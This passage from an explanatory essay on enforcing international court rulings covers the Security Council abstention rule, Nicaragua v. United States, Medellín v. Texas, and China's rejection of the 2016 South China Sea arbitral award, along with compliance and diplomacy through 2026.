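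A supporter of Nicaragua could answer that Article 94(2) only lets the Council take up the matter, and that the Council then acts under its powers elsewhere in the Charter. A call for compliance would then be a Chapter VI recommendation, and the United States would have had to abstain. This is a respectable reading, and it fits the October draft, which ordered nothing. But on the same reading, sanctions and other coercive measures would fall under Chapter VII, where parties to a dispute keep their votes. The abstention rule can at most stop the losing state from vetoing a request that it comply; that state could still veto measures to compel it. For this reason, *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, judged the rule "essentially worthless".

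States have also largely stopped observing it. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) cites UN records of eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and one scholar's count of 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. Britain complied in 1947, for example, by abstaining when the Council considered its complaint against Albania over the mines in the Corfu Channel. Britain lost little by abstaining, since the Council went on to recommend the ICJ hearing it wanted. In 1960, over Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann, Argentina became the last member to cite the rule as its reason for not voting.

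The best recent test of the Article 27(3) duty to abstain came in March 2014, when Russia vetoed a draft resolution declaring that the referendum it was about to hold in Crimea would have no validity. *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) places the draft within Chapter VI because it urged the parties to settle their dispute through dialogue. Even so, no Council member said that Russia had to abstain. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members kept quiet to protect their own votes in future disputes, which seems the most likely explanation.

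Sources disagree about whether the rule still has legal force. In 2014 Security Council Report thought that it had vanished by tacit agreement. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, disagrees, and the protests since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine support his view. The Pact for the Future, a declaration that world leaders adopted in September 2024, calls for full adherence to Article 27(3). At a Council debate in November 2025, nine speakers from outside the Council asked for the same, but no Council member did. For now, abstention remains "obligatory in theory but voluntary in practice", as Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* described it.

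### What became of the money

The 1986 judgment left the two governments to agree on the amount of reparation, and the Court would set it if they could not. Nicaragua had asked for an immediate award of $370.2 million as a minimum for its direct losses, but the Court declined to grant it at that stage. In March 1988 Nicaragua filed a full claim for about $12 billion. The United States did not respond.

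In February 1990 Ortega lost an election to Violeta Chamorro. Before leaving office, the Sandinistas passed a law requiring the government to pursue the claim. The United States, now Nicaragua's main hope for aid, wanted Chamorro to drop it. The new assembly repealed the law in 1991, and that September Nicaragua told the Court it was giving up any further right of action based on the case. Its letter mentioned agreements with the United States to promote Nicaragua's economic development. The Court removed the case from its list on 26 September without ever deciding how much compensation the United States owed.

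Nicaragua may have gained something from its judgment, since it gave up a claim that the United States wanted dropped and received American help. It is impossible to say how much the claim added to that help, because the United States had other good reasons to support the government that had defeated the Sandinistas.

Ortega returned to the presidency in 2007 and has said repeatedly that the United States still owes the money. In 2023 his government wrote to the UN Secretary-General to demand it. His case is weak, because a change of president does not normally cancel a state's commitment and the 1991 letter broadly waived the right to sue. Nicaragua also could not easily bring a new case, since both of its original grounds for jurisdiction lapsed in 1986.

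### Other ways to enforce a judgment

The General Assembly can adopt a resolution that a veto has blocked in the Council, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. Its vote of November 1986 did not stop American money from reaching the contras. Congress ended military aid to them in 1988 after a long domestic debate in which the Court's ruling played a small part. Since 2022 the Assembly has met to debate almost every veto, which at least obliges the state that cast it to hear the objections. The Assembly can also recommend that states set up new bodies. After it called for a register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine, the Council of Europe created one in 2023. Such a register, which Nicaragua did not have, preserves claims until someone is willing to pay them.

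**Countermeasures** are proportionate steps short of force that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a trade agreement, which an injured state may take to make the wrongdoer comply. A state can use them without a judgment, but if it is wrong about the law, it has itself broken a treaty. A judgment removes most of that risk, which may be the most practical benefit a powerful winner gets from the Court. This was of no use to Nicaragua, because the United States had already imposed a trade embargo on it in 1985 and Nicaragua had nothing to withhold that the United States would miss. A large economy that won a case over an attack on its data centres would be far better placed.

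**National courts** have police and bailiffs, so a judgment they enforced would be hard to ignore. In *Committee of U.S. Citizens Living in Nicaragua v. Reagan*, American citizens and organisations asked the federal courts to stop the funding of the contras because it violated the ICJ's judgment. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim in 1988. Congress had voted for the money after the United States joined the UN Charter, and in American courts a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. The judges also held that Article 94 creates duties between states, so private citizens cannot sue under it. They did not say that the funding was lawful under international law.

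The Supreme Court went further in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In a case brought by Mexico, the ICJ had ruled that American courts must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans, including José Medellín, who was on death row in Texas. This time the president, George W. Bush, wanted to comply, and he directed the state courts to carry out the ruling. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas six to three.

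Chief Justice John Roberts, whose old White House files held the memorandum on leaving the Nicaragua case, wrote the opinion in Medellín v. Texas. He read "undertakes to comply" in Article 94(1) as a promise that the political branches would act, so it did not make the ICJ's ruling law in American courts. The president could not make the ruling law alone, and Congress had passed no statute doing so. Roberts argued that Article 94(2) supported this reading. Because the Charter's only remedy for noncompliance was an appeal to the Security Council, he reasoned, the United States had always kept the option of disobeying a ruling and vetoing its enforcement. It would lose that option if American judges enforced ICJ rulings automatically.

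In Medellín v. Texas, the majority treated a weakness of the UN system as a reason for national courts to do nothing, though it did not doubt that the United States was obliged under international law to comply with the International Court of Justice's judgment. The dissenters, led by Justice Stephen Breyer, thought the treaties did bind American judges. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

A winner could also try to seize the loser's property in a third country, but state immunity protects embassies, warships and most other property that governments own for public purposes.

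### When the loser has a friend on the Council

A state without a veto can still escape enforcement under Article 94(2) if a permanent member is willing to use its veto for it. The United States has cast 94 vetoes since 1970, according to Security Council Report, most often to block decisions it thought would harm Israel. Russia vetoed 18 drafts on Syria after war began there in 2011, and China joined it on ten. France and Britain have not used the veto since shortly after the Cold War ended.

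The abstention rule is even weaker here, because the protector is usually not a party to the dispute. Council members have debated whether "party" should include a country that gives one side substantial military and political support, but they have never agreed on a wider meaning.

A government that won a judgment over a strike on an AI facility could therefore expect no help from the Council if the attacker was a permanent member or a close ally of one. Its lawyers would do better to plan for countermeasures, or for trading the claim in a later settlement, as Chamorro did. If no permanent member shielded the attacker, nine votes would be enough for the Council to act, though it would be using Article 94(2) for the first time.

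## Declaring a ruling void: China and the 2016 South China Sea award

In the Nicaragua case, the United States contested jurisdiction in court and withdrew when it lost on that point. China never took part in the arbitration that the Philippines began against it in January 2013 over the South China Sea. It maintained in published papers and diplomatic notes that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction. When they ruled for the Philippines in July 2016, China declared the award null and void. A government that takes this position can still accept that valid rulings bind it, because it denies only that this ruling was valid.

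China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia all keep outposts in the Spratly Islands, a group of islets, rocks and reefs in the southern part of the sea. Chinese maps have enclosed most of the sea within a dashed line since 1948. The immediate dispute was over Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 nautical miles west of the main Philippine island. In April 2012 a Philippine naval ship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen there, and Chinese vessels intervened. China has controlled the shoal since the stand-off that followed.

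### How China had consented

UNCLOS gives a coastal state sovereignty over a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles. It also gives the state sole control of the fish, oil and gas in an exclusive economic zone (EEZ) of up to 200 nautical miles, though ships of all countries may sail there. The treaty has one of the widest compromissory clauses in existence. Under Part XV, any state that joins accepts that another member may take it to a court or tribunal over what the treaty means or how it applies. A member may choose the ICJ, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea or one of two kinds of arbitration. If it makes no choice, the dispute goes to arbitration under Annex VII. China ratified UNCLOS in 1996 without making a choice, so the Philippines needed no further consent from China to begin arbitration.

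Members cannot write their own reservations, but Article 298 lets them exclude certain subjects from compulsory settlement. They may do so when they join or at any later time, according to Tufts University's *LOSC Dispute Resolution Provisions*. On 25 August 2006 China excluded everything that Article 298 allows: disputes about sea boundaries, historic bays and titles, military activities, some law enforcement, and matters before the Security Council. Ownership of the islands was also outside compulsory settlement, because UNCLOS does not deal with sovereignty over land.

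The Philippines therefore had to sue over the South China Sea without asking who owned the islands or where the boundaries ran. Its lawyers made fifteen requests, asking for a declaration that China's rights at sea came from UNCLOS and not from history, a ruling on the legal status of particular reefs and rocks, and findings that Chinese conduct around them had broken the treaty. A rock that cannot support human life has no EEZ whoever owns it, so the arbitrators could rule on its status without deciding who owned it. China's Foreign Ministry, in its *Position Paper of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (2014), complained that the Philippines had "cunningly packaged" a territorial dispute. There is some truth in that, but any applicant with a narrow basis for jurisdiction has to shape its case to fit.

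### Five arbitrators and a registry

Annex VII lets each side appoint one of the five arbitrators and help choose the other three. The Philippines named Rüdiger Wolfrum, a German judge. China sent the claim back and named nobody, so the president of the Hamburg tribunal appointed the remaining four, who came from Ghana, France, Poland and the Netherlands.

Those five people made the award, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration served only as their registry. Writers often get this wrong. *Ten Years of the South China Sea Arbitral Award* (IDSA, 2026), from an Indian defence institute, described the award as a ruling by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, and *Philippines v. China Aftermath*, a law-journal article by Isangat, attributed it to that court's "Arbitral Tribunal". The mistake makes a panel that existed for one case sound like a standing court. Some news reports confused the panel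 with the ICJ, which sits in the same building, and the ICJ posted a notice on its website saying that it had played no part.

### China's objections and the answers

China published its position paper on 7 December 2014, shortly before its written defence was due, and warned that nobody should treat the paper as participation. The arbitrators treated it as an objection to jurisdiction anyway. They held a separate hearing on jurisdiction in July 2015 and pressed the Philippines on possible obstacles that China had not raised. In a unanimous award on 29 October 2015, they accepted jurisdiction over seven of the Philippines' fifteen requests, postponed the decision on jurisdiction over seven more to the merits stage, and told the Philippines to clarify the last one (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Tribunal Renders Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility*, 2015).

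China's main argument was that the dispute was really about territory. A state has rights at sea because it owns a coast, or, as the ICJ has put it, "the land dominates the sea". China reasoned that nobody could say whether its claims at sea were too large until someone decided who owned the Spratlys, and that these arbitrators had no power to decide ownership.

The arbitrators replied that two countries can have several disputes at once. They thought the Philippine requests would not force them to decide ownership, openly or by implication, and that the Philippines was not really trying to strengthen its own claim to the islands. They could assume for the sake of argument that China owned every island and still work out how much sea each one entitled it to.

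This is convincing for anything that stays above water at high tide, but less so for low-tide elevations, which are reefs that the sea covers at high tide. China claimed some of these as territory too. It pointed out that in 2001 the ICJ had found that treaty law did not settle whether a state could own one, and it dismissed an unqualified statement in a 2012 ICJ judgment that no state could. The arbitrators followed the 2012 judgment. When they later placed Mischief Reef, a low-tide elevation, in the Philippine EEZ, they in effect rejected a Chinese territorial claim. This was probably China's best point, though it affects only a few of the reefs and none of the islands.

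China also warned that if a state could split an excluded dispute into pieces and sue over each one, the declarations that 35 states had filed under Article 298 would be worth nothing. Other cases suggest that arbitrators still take the limits on their jurisdiction seriously. In March 2015 an Annex VII tribunal refused to decide whether Britain was the "coastal state" of the Chagos Islands, because Mauritius was really asking who owned them. In 2020 the arbitrators in Ukraine's Black Sea case refused to hear any claim that depended on who owns Crimea.

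As a fallback, China argued that the case was about **delimitation**, the drawing of a boundary between two states' zones, which it had excluded from compulsory arbitration in 2006. To draw a boundary, judges first establish what zones each coast and island generates, then weigh the relevant circumstances to reach a fair line. China accused the Philippines of presenting a few of these steps as separate disputes. The arbitrators answered that whether a state has a zone at all is a different question from how to divide two zones that overlap.

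The arbitrators accepted that China's objection might still succeed in part. If even one Spratly island generated an EEZ, that zone might overlap with the Philippine one, and they could not judge China's actions in the overlap without first drawing a boundary. Partly for this reason, they postponed many of the requests. Their jurisdiction over some of China's most contested actions would depend on the legal status of a few very small islands.

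China's remaining objection was that the two governments had agreed to settle their disputes only by negotiation. Article 281 blocks compulsory procedures where the parties have agreed on another method and their agreement excludes any further procedure. China cited joint statements going back to 1995 and a 2002 declaration with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, in which the signatories "undertake" to resolve disputes through negotiation. It relied on an ICJ ruling that "undertake" creates an obligation. (Chief Justice Roberts read the word much more weakly in *Medellín*.) The arbitrators held that the 2002 declaration was a political document with no binding force, and that neither it nor the joint statements ruled out other methods.

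China's position was awkward because China claimed both that negotiation was the only permitted way to settle the dispute and that the two governments had never negotiated about these questions. The arbitrators found that the governments had at least discussed how to settle it. The Philippines wanted talks among all the neighbouring states, while China would accept only bilateral ones. International law does not require a government to keep negotiating once it concludes that the possibilities are exhausted.

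### What the arbitrators found

The final award, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration published as *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), was also unanimous. The arbitrators had hired their own experts on coral reefs and navigation, held a hearing on the merits in November 2015, and sent China daily transcripts and invited it to comment.

Before ruling on China's claim to historic rights, the arbitrators had to decide whether it fell under China's exclusion of disputes about "historic titles". They read that phrase as covering claims to sovereignty over an area of sea. Within the dashed line, China had claimed only rights to the fish and oil, and it said that it respected other countries' freedom to sail and fly through, which a sovereign would not have to allow in the same way. The exclusion therefore did not apply, and the claim failed on the merits. When China joined UNCLOS, it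 accepted a complete division of the sea's resources, and any older rights to resources in other states' EEZs lapsed. The arbitrators also doubted that such rights had ever existed. Before UNCLOS, as the Peace Palace Library's *The South China Sea Arbitration* summarises the reasoning, these waters were mostly high seas where anyone could fish. Chinese fishermen there were using a freedom that everyone had, which could not give China an exclusive right.

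The arbitrators then classified the reefs and rocks. The table is based on a summary by U.S. Pacific Command in *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitral Award* (2026). The Command is an interested party, but its summary is accurate on this point.

| Status | Zones it generates | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Rock: above water at high tide, but unable to sustain human habitation or an economic life of its own | Territorial sea, but no EEZ | Scarborough Shoal, Cuarteron, Fiery Cross, Johnson, McKennan, Gaven (North), and the larger Spratly islands such as Itu Aba and Thitu |
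| Low-tide elevation | None of its own | Mischief, Second Thomas, Subi, Hughes, Gaven (South) |

The arbitrators rejected some of the Philippines' claims. The Philippines had argued that Gaven and McKennan were low-tide elevations, but the arbitrators found that McKennan and the northern Gaven reef stay above water at high tide.

The most disputed finding is that Itu Aba, the largest natural island in the Spratlys, does not generate an EEZ. Taiwan holds the island, which has vegetation and wells. The arbitrators held that to generate an EEZ, an island must be able, in its natural condition, to support a stable community or an economic life that does not depend on outside resources. Garrisons that live on shipped supplies did not meet that test, nor did visiting fishermen or the companies that once dug guano there. Many lawyers think the test is too strict, and it casts doubt on the EEZs that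 Japan, France and the United States claim around remote islets. If Itu Aba had generated an EEZ, the arbitrators would have lost jurisdiction over much of what China had done at Mischief Reef. Because no Spratly island generated one, there were no overlapping EEZs to divide, and both Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal lay in the Philippine EEZ.

With that settled, most of the complaints about Chinese conduct succeeded:

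- **Oil and fishing in the EEZ.** China had interfered with Philippine oil exploration at Reed Bank, and had failed to stop Chinese boats from fishing at Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal.
- **Scarborough Shoal.** China had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from their traditional grounds since May 2012. The arbitrators left open who owned the shoal. They said that they would have ruled the same way against the Philippines if it had shut out Chinese fishermen.
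- **Dangerous sailing.** Chinese patrol vessels had risked collisions with Philippine ships near Scarborough Shoal in April and May 2012.
- **Reef damage.** China had tolerated the harvesting of endangered species, including giant clams that crews dug out with boat propellers. Its construction on seven reefs had done severe and irreparable harm to the coral.
- **Island-building during the case.** China had made the dispute worse while the arbitrators were considering it, partly by burying evidence of what the reefs had looked like in their natural state.

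IDSA puts the new land at about 3,200 acres. The arbitrators did not order China to remove any of it, and the Philippines had not asked for compensation. The Philippines had asked for a declaration that China must respect Philippine rights in future, but the arbitrators thought this unnecessary because the treaty already bound both countries.

### When is an activity military?

Article 298 of UNCLOS lets states exclude "disputes concerning military activities", as quoted in the United Nations' *Declarations and statements*. All four great powers that belong to the treaty have done so, and the United States has never joined. The military exception is the treaty's most important one for disputes over attacks. The arbitrators considered it for two reefs some 20 nautical miles apart and found that it barred the claims at one but not at the other.

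The Philippines ran an old naval ship, the *Sierra Madre*, aground on Second Thomas Shoal in 1999 and has kept a small detachment of marines on board ever since. It complained that after the arbitration began, Chinese vessels endangered the marines' health by blocking ships bringing fresh troops and supplies. The arbitrators held that they could not hear this claim because the dispute was military, although it was the claim in which the Philippines' own people were in the greatest danger. They reasoned that a dispute is military only if it concerns military activities, so the mere presence of armed forces would not be enough. But here Philippine marines directly faced Chinese naval, coast guard and other government vessels, and the arbitrators could hardly imagine a more military situation.

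China put up its first structures at Mischief Reef in 1995 and called them shelters for fishermen. During the arbitration it dredged up an artificial island there with a long runway. Under UNCLOS, only the coastal state may build or authorise such structures in its EEZ, so the construction was plainly illegal once the arbitrators had placed the reef in the Philippine zone, provided that they had jurisdiction. Most observers assumed that the island had a military purpose, but Chinese officials had said repeatedly that its main purpose was civilian, and President Xi Jinping had said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratlys. The arbitrators would not call the work military when China's own leaders had insisted that it was not, so the exception for military activities did not apply.

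China's official line was not entirely consistent. In June 2016, two weeks before the award, its Foreign Ministry (2016) defended the "necessary defense installations" on its reefs while denying that they amounted to militarisation. A Chinese lawyer at the hearing could have pointed to these installations, and might have kept Mischief Reef out of the case by admitting that the island was a base. That admission would have harmed China's relations with its neighbours. China avoided the choice by staying away, and the arbitrators held it to its press statements. It has since stationed missiles and combat aircraft on its artificial islands, but this does not undo the 2016 finding of jurisdiction.

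Later cases have not extended the exception to everything that involves a warship. In November 2018 Russian vessels fired on three Ukrainian naval ships near the Kerch Strait and seized them. Annex VII arbitrators decided in 2022 that the confrontation at sea was a military activity, which they could not judge, but that the later detention of the ships and crews was not. The exception therefore gives an attacker the most protection for the attack itself. A missile strike on a ship or platform at sea that housed AI computers would be a very clear case of military activity.

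### Who could declare the award void?

China concluded from its objections that the tribunal had no jurisdiction and that its awards therefore bound nobody. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2015), issued the day after the October 2015 award, called that award "null and void", and the ministry used the same words about the final award in July 2016. The Chinese Society of International Law defended the position at book length in 2018, and the state broadcaster CGTN was still repeating it in *Why is the South China Sea 'arbitration award' illegal, null and void?* (2026).

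Lawyers have long accepted that an arbitral award can be void if the arbitrators exceeded the powers the parties gave them, took bribes or seriously violated basic rules of procedure. The International Law Commission, a UN expert body, listed such grounds in model rules it adopted in 1958. If the five arbitrators had drawn a sea boundary or awarded Scarborough Shoal to the Philippines, China would have had a strong case for declaring the award void.

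China has no answer to Article 288(4) of UNCLOS, under which a tribunal itself settles any dispute about its jurisdiction. In its position paper, China quoted this provision and said that it respected it, but added that a tribunal using the power must not override a state's consent or its choice of how to settle disputes. Whether China had consented was the question the arbitrators had to decide, and if each respondent could reopen that question after losing, Article 288(4) would have no effect. China also proposed that when two states disagree about whether a declaration covers a dispute, the applicant should first take the matter up with the respondent, which would nearly give every respondent a veto. Arbitrators can make mistakes about jurisdiction, and these five may have made one about Itu Aba. But a state that has agreed to let them decide has accepted that risk, and would need to show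 an obvious abuse of their powers to call the award void.

China's absence does not by itself defeat its argument. Staying away neither creates nor removes a tribunal's jurisdiction, and China has always insisted that it had a lawful right not to participate. But its absence does weaken some of its complaints about how the tribunal was formed. After the award, Chinese officials protested that Shunji Yanai, the president of the Hamburg tribunal who had appointed four of the five arbitrators, was Japanese, and that Japan had its own island dispute with China. China could have appointed one arbitrator itself and had a say in three others. It could also have appeared solely to contest jurisdiction, as the United States did in 1984. Isangat worries that losing states will not obey awards like this one unless they see the process as legitimate, and proposes amending the UNCLOS rules on how parties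 form tribunals and what happens when one party stays away. That might help with a state that is undecided about taking part, but it is hard to believe it would have changed China's mind.

No court can rule on China's claim that the award is void unless China agrees. An Annex VII award is final and cannot be appealed unless the parties agreed to an appeal procedure beforehand. Either party may ask the same arbitrators to decide what the award means or how to carry it out, but not to annul it. The 1958 model rules would have sent disputes over whether an award is void to the ICJ, but states never turned those rules into a treaty.

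Other governments have let judges decide whether an award was void. Nicaragua refused for decades to carry out a 1906 award by the King of Spain on its border with Honduras, arguing that the award was void. In 1957 the two countries agreed to put the question to the ICJ, which upheld the award in 1960, and Nicaragua gave up the territory. Guinea-Bissau asked the ICJ to annul an award on its sea boundary with Senegal and lost in 1991. In 1978 Argentina instead declared void an award that gave Chile three islands near Cape Horn. The two countries came close to war that December. After the Pope mediated, Argentina accepted in a 1984 treaty that the islands were Chile's.

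UNCLOS has no committee that can annul an award, so China has never had to defend its claim that the 2016 award is void before anyone with the power to reject it. The 1965 convention on disputes between states and foreign investors provides for one, and the losing side can ask it to annul an award if the arbitrators manifestly exceeded their powers. A state that refuses to comply without requesting annulment has to explain why it did not use this procedure.

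## What the South China Sea award changed in ten years of rejection

China has treated the 2016 award as void for ten years, and its hold on parts of the South China Sea is tighter now than when the arbitrators ruled. Whether the award failed depends on whether one judges it by compliance or by its effects. **Compliance** means doing what a ruling requires, while an **effect** is any change the ruling causes, in the losing state or elsewhere. A state can comply for reasons unrelated to the ruling, and a ruling that the loser ignores can still change what other governments do. Schultheiss (2025), in *Can International Tribunals Maintain Impact in an Era of Great Power Competition?*, builds his argument on this distinction. He describes China's behaviour as "largely noncompliant and undeterred", but thinks the award changed how China's neighbours and several outside powers act.

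### China's conduct, finding by finding

China's compliance is hard to grade because the arbitrators mostly declared what rights each country had and gave China no list of things to do. Soon after the award, Lawfare judged that China was neither clearly complying with most of it nor clearly violating it. By 2019 China's compliance was worse. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), part of the Washington think tank CSIS, divided the award into 11 findings in *Failing or Incomplete* and concluded that China complied with two. The last column below gives an example of China's conduct, from after 2019 where there is one.

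| Finding | Did China comply in 2019? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| China has no historic rights beyond the zones UNCLOS allows | No | Repeated the claim in July 2026 |
| Neither Scarborough Shoal nor any Spratly island generates an EEZ | Unclear | Claims an EEZ from its islands without saying which ones generate it |
| Second Thomas Shoal is in the Philippine EEZ | No | Still calls the shoal Chinese |
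| China built illegally on Mischief Reef | No | Still occupied the reef in 2025 |
| It unlawfully blocked oil exploration at Reed Bank | No | Was still blocking it in 2019 |
| Its fishing ban unlawfully covered Philippine waters | No | Manila protested against the ban again in 2024 |
| It failed to stop its boats fishing in the Philippine EEZ | No | Hundreds of boats were in the Spratlys daily in 2019 |
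| It unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen from Scarborough Shoal | Yes | Put barriers across the entrance in April 2026 |
| It tolerated the harvesting of endangered species | No | Clam harvesting had resumed by 2019 after a lull |
| Its island-building illegally damaged reefs | Yes | Finished its Spratly landfill in 2016 |
| Its ships endangered Philippine ones | No | Rammed a boat in September 2026, according to Manila |

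The award probably deserves little credit for China's halt to land-building in the Spratlys or for the return of Filipino fishermen to Scarborough Shoal. China stopped building land in the Spratlys because it had run out of space there. *10 Years After the Permanent Court of Arbitration Ruling* (Owen and Guajardo, 2026) reports that China has since begun a new island at Antelope Reef, which is in the Paracels and was not part of the case. At Scarborough Shoal, China let Filipino fishermen return to the outside of the reef in late 2016, but not to the lagoon. AMTI saw this as a goodwill gesture to the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, who was playing down the award. Access improved when the Philippines stopped talking about the award and worsened after it took the award up again, the opposite of what one would expect if the award had been responsible.

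The situation at Scarborough Shoal has worsened a great deal. *Occupational Risk?* (Sato, 2026) used ship-tracking data to add up the days each Chinese coast guard ship spent there. The total was 516 in 2024, 1,099 in 2025 and 933 in the first half of 2026. The ships now cover every approach out to about 30 nautical miles. China also declared a nature reserve at the shoal in September 2025. Since the arbitrators did not decide who owns Scarborough, the reserve does not by itself contradict the award, but shutting out Filipino fishermen does. In July 2026, Chinese ships used water cannon there during a second day of clashes (Wang, 2026, *Beijing and Manila trade blame over second day of Scarborough Shoal clashes*).

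At Second Thomas Shoal, the dispute is about supplies for the marines on the *Sierra Madre*. The arbitrators declined to rule on China's blockade, so turning back a supply boat does not in itself breach the award, but China breaches it by claiming the shoal as its own to justify doing so. In July 2024, after violent confrontations, the two governments reached an unpublished understanding on supply missions, and they have disagreed about its terms ever since. In July 2026 Manila insisted that it needs no permission (Interaksyon, *Philippines says China shoal deal needs no permission for resupply*, 2026). On 24 September the Chinese coast guard intercepted a supply boat. Fan wrote in a Chinese state newspaper that missions may go ahead only if China agrees (*China Coast Guard thwarts Philippine illegal resupply attempt around Ren'ai Jiao*, 2026). A delivery on 21 October went through "with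 approval from the Chinese side", according to Xinhua's *China Coast Guard monitors latest Philippine resupply activity at Ren'ai Jiao* (2026).

This complicates Schultheiss's argument that the understanding shows the award still limits what Manila will accept. He conceded that the understanding would contradict the award if China could use it to delay or withhold supplies, but in 2025 he thought China could not. The September interception suggests that it can, although Manila has not accepted China's reading.

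Mischief Reef is the simplest case. To comply, China would have to abandon its naval and air base there or ask the Philippines for permission to keep it. China has done neither, and AMTI thought this was the part of the award it was hardest to imagine China ever obeying.

Other confrontations have continued since the summer. The Philippine coast guard said a Chinese coast guard ship rammed a Philippine boat near another shoal in September, while China blamed the Philippines. MarineLink's *Chinese Coast Guard Monitors Philippine Vessel Resupplying in South China Sea* (2026) also reported that in October Manila summoned China's ambassador over remarks it took as a threat of force, which he denied. On 5 December China used water cannon on a Philippine coast guard ship east of the Dongsha islands, far north of the reefs in the case. China said the ship had endangered a Chinese research vessel,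 according to Global Times' *CCG takes necessary measures against Philippine Coast Guard vessel* (2026).

### Manila shelves the award, then revives it

Duterte became president twelve days before the award and set it aside in the hope of better relations with Beijing. AMTI wrote that international pressure on China to comply had disappeared by 2019. That year Duterte said he had made a secret verbal deal with President Xi in 2016, under which he would overlook Chinese fishing in the Philippine EEZ and Filipinos could fish at Scarborough. The award had recognized Philippine fishing rights in both places, so such a deal would have given up one right to exercise the other.

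Duterte's government began to change course before he left office. In 2020 its foreign ministry called the award "non-negotiable", Rappler reported, and in June 2022, in Duterte's last days as president, the government ended talks with China on joint oil and gas development. Schultheiss links that decision to the award, because the talks concerned an area that China cannot lawfully claim. The foreign secretary at the time blamed the Philippine constitution, which keeps natural resources under state control. The explanations are compatible, since the constitution was an obstacle only if the oil and gas were Philippine, as the arbitrators had found.

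Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who succeeded Duterte, sent out more patrols and publicised what Chinese ships did to them. When he took office, eight governments were publicly calling on China to comply with the award. By 2025 there were 26, plus the European Union, according to Gregory Poling in CSIS's *How to Slay a Giant*. Poling wanted Manila to ask the UN General Assembly to demand compliance. He estimated that the Philippines would win by at least 62 votes to 44, but Philippine officials have long feared losing.

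Marcos's government also wrote the award into domestic law. The Maritime Zones Act of November 2024 requires the Philippines to exercise its rights at sea in accordance with the award, so a future president who wanted to set it aside again would face a legal obstacle. China barred the act's main author, former senator Francis Tolentino, from its territory in July 2025. In June 2026 it imposed sanctions on the defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro. Collinson (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, thinks these measures show China shifting its targets from its critics to the officials who carry out Philippine policy.

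### How the neighbours used the reasoning

In December 2019 Malaysia filed a claim to seabed more than 200 nautical miles from its coast, which set off an exchange of diplomatic notes at the UN. During 2020 the Philippines, Vietnam, Indonesia and Malaysia all took positions on which maritime claims are lawful, and these matched central parts of the award. Vietnam and Malaysia did not mention the award. Schultheiss thinks their notes matter more than an endorsement would, because the two states adopted the arbitrators' conclusions as their own legal position. Every other government that sent a note, except China's, supported some part of the award.

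Schultheiss argues that the four countries now bring a shared minimum demand to talks with China, which they did not do before 2016. He points out that when the Philippines and Vietnam filed seabed claims in 2024, they followed Malaysia in measuring from their main coasts, not from any Spratly island.

The change was smaller than he implies. Malaysia and Vietnam had measured a joint claim from their main coasts in 2009, and Indonesia told the UN in 2010 that very small, remote features should not have an EEZ. The award seems to have strengthened a position that three of the four were already moving towards. The award has not made them allies. Malaysia protested against both the Philippine seabed claim and the Maritime Zones Act, because Manila still claims the Malaysian state of Sabah. Vietnam and Malaysia have seldom used the award in their diplomacy with China, according to The Irish Times'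 *Dispute in South China Sea between China and Philippines*.

### The tenth anniversary

On 12 July 2026, the Philippines and 13 other governments called the award "final, legally binding, and definitive between China and the Philippines" and urged both parties to abide by it (German Federal Foreign Office, *Joint Statement on the Tenth Anniversary of the Philippines-China South China Sea*, 2026). The others were the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Estonia, Germany, Italy, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, New Zealand, Romania and Slovenia. The European Union (2026) said separately that the parties must respect and fully implement the award.

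China's foreign ministry replied the same day that the award was a "worthless piece of paper". The full text, in China Daily's *China issues statement on certain countries' playing up of South China Sea* (2026), also makes a better argument by asking whether the award's supporters had given up their own claims around islands that would fail the same test. Japan and the United States, which both signed, have not. The signatories had called the award binding "between China and the Philippines", which is correct in law and does not commit them to the arbitrators' strict definition of an island.

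In January 2025, AMTI's *Arbitration Support Tracker* counted 27 governments that had called for both sides to respect the award. Another 17 had spoken well of it without calling for compliance, and eight had rejected it. The joint statement adds Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia, which brings the first group to at least 31, or 37 if the EU's statement counts for every member. Even 37 is less than a fifth of the UN's members.

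Which states did not sign matters more than how many did. The Philippines was the only ASEAN member to sign, and ASEAN issued no statement. ASEAN has never officially recognised the award (Teng-Westergaard, 2026, *Manila Marks a Decade of the South China Sea Ruling*). Any member can block a joint text, and in 2016 ASEAN's foreign ministers could not agree even to mention the award.

### The code of conduct

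ASEAN and China have spent more than twenty years negotiating a code of conduct for the sea, to follow the non-binding declaration they signed in 2002. In 2023 they agreed to finish by 2026. The Philippines, which chaired ASEAN in 2026, made the talks monthly but still missed the deadline. Its foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, announced on 15 November that negotiators had provisionally agreed on about 80 per cent of the paragraphs (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026*).

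That figure overstates the progress, since the negotiators had settled only one of four major issues, the new code's relationship to the 2002 declaration. They still disagree about which waters the code will cover and whether it will be legally binding. Diplomats quoted in ABC News' *China and ASEAN make progress on South China Sea pact* (2026) said the definitions of sensitive terms were also unsettled. In June, Lazaro had given "self-restraint" as an example. She now expects the talks to take another five or six months, with Singapore as chair.

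The Philippines wants the code of conduct to incorporate the award, and China refuses. Schultheiss reports that several Southeast Asian governments have rejected draft provisions inconsistent with the award. If the final text covers the whole sea without specifying which waters belong to which country, China will have regained through negotiation some of the ambiguity it lost in 2016. Some Filipino analysts would rather have no code than a weak one that restrains the Philippines more than China.

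### Law or alliances?

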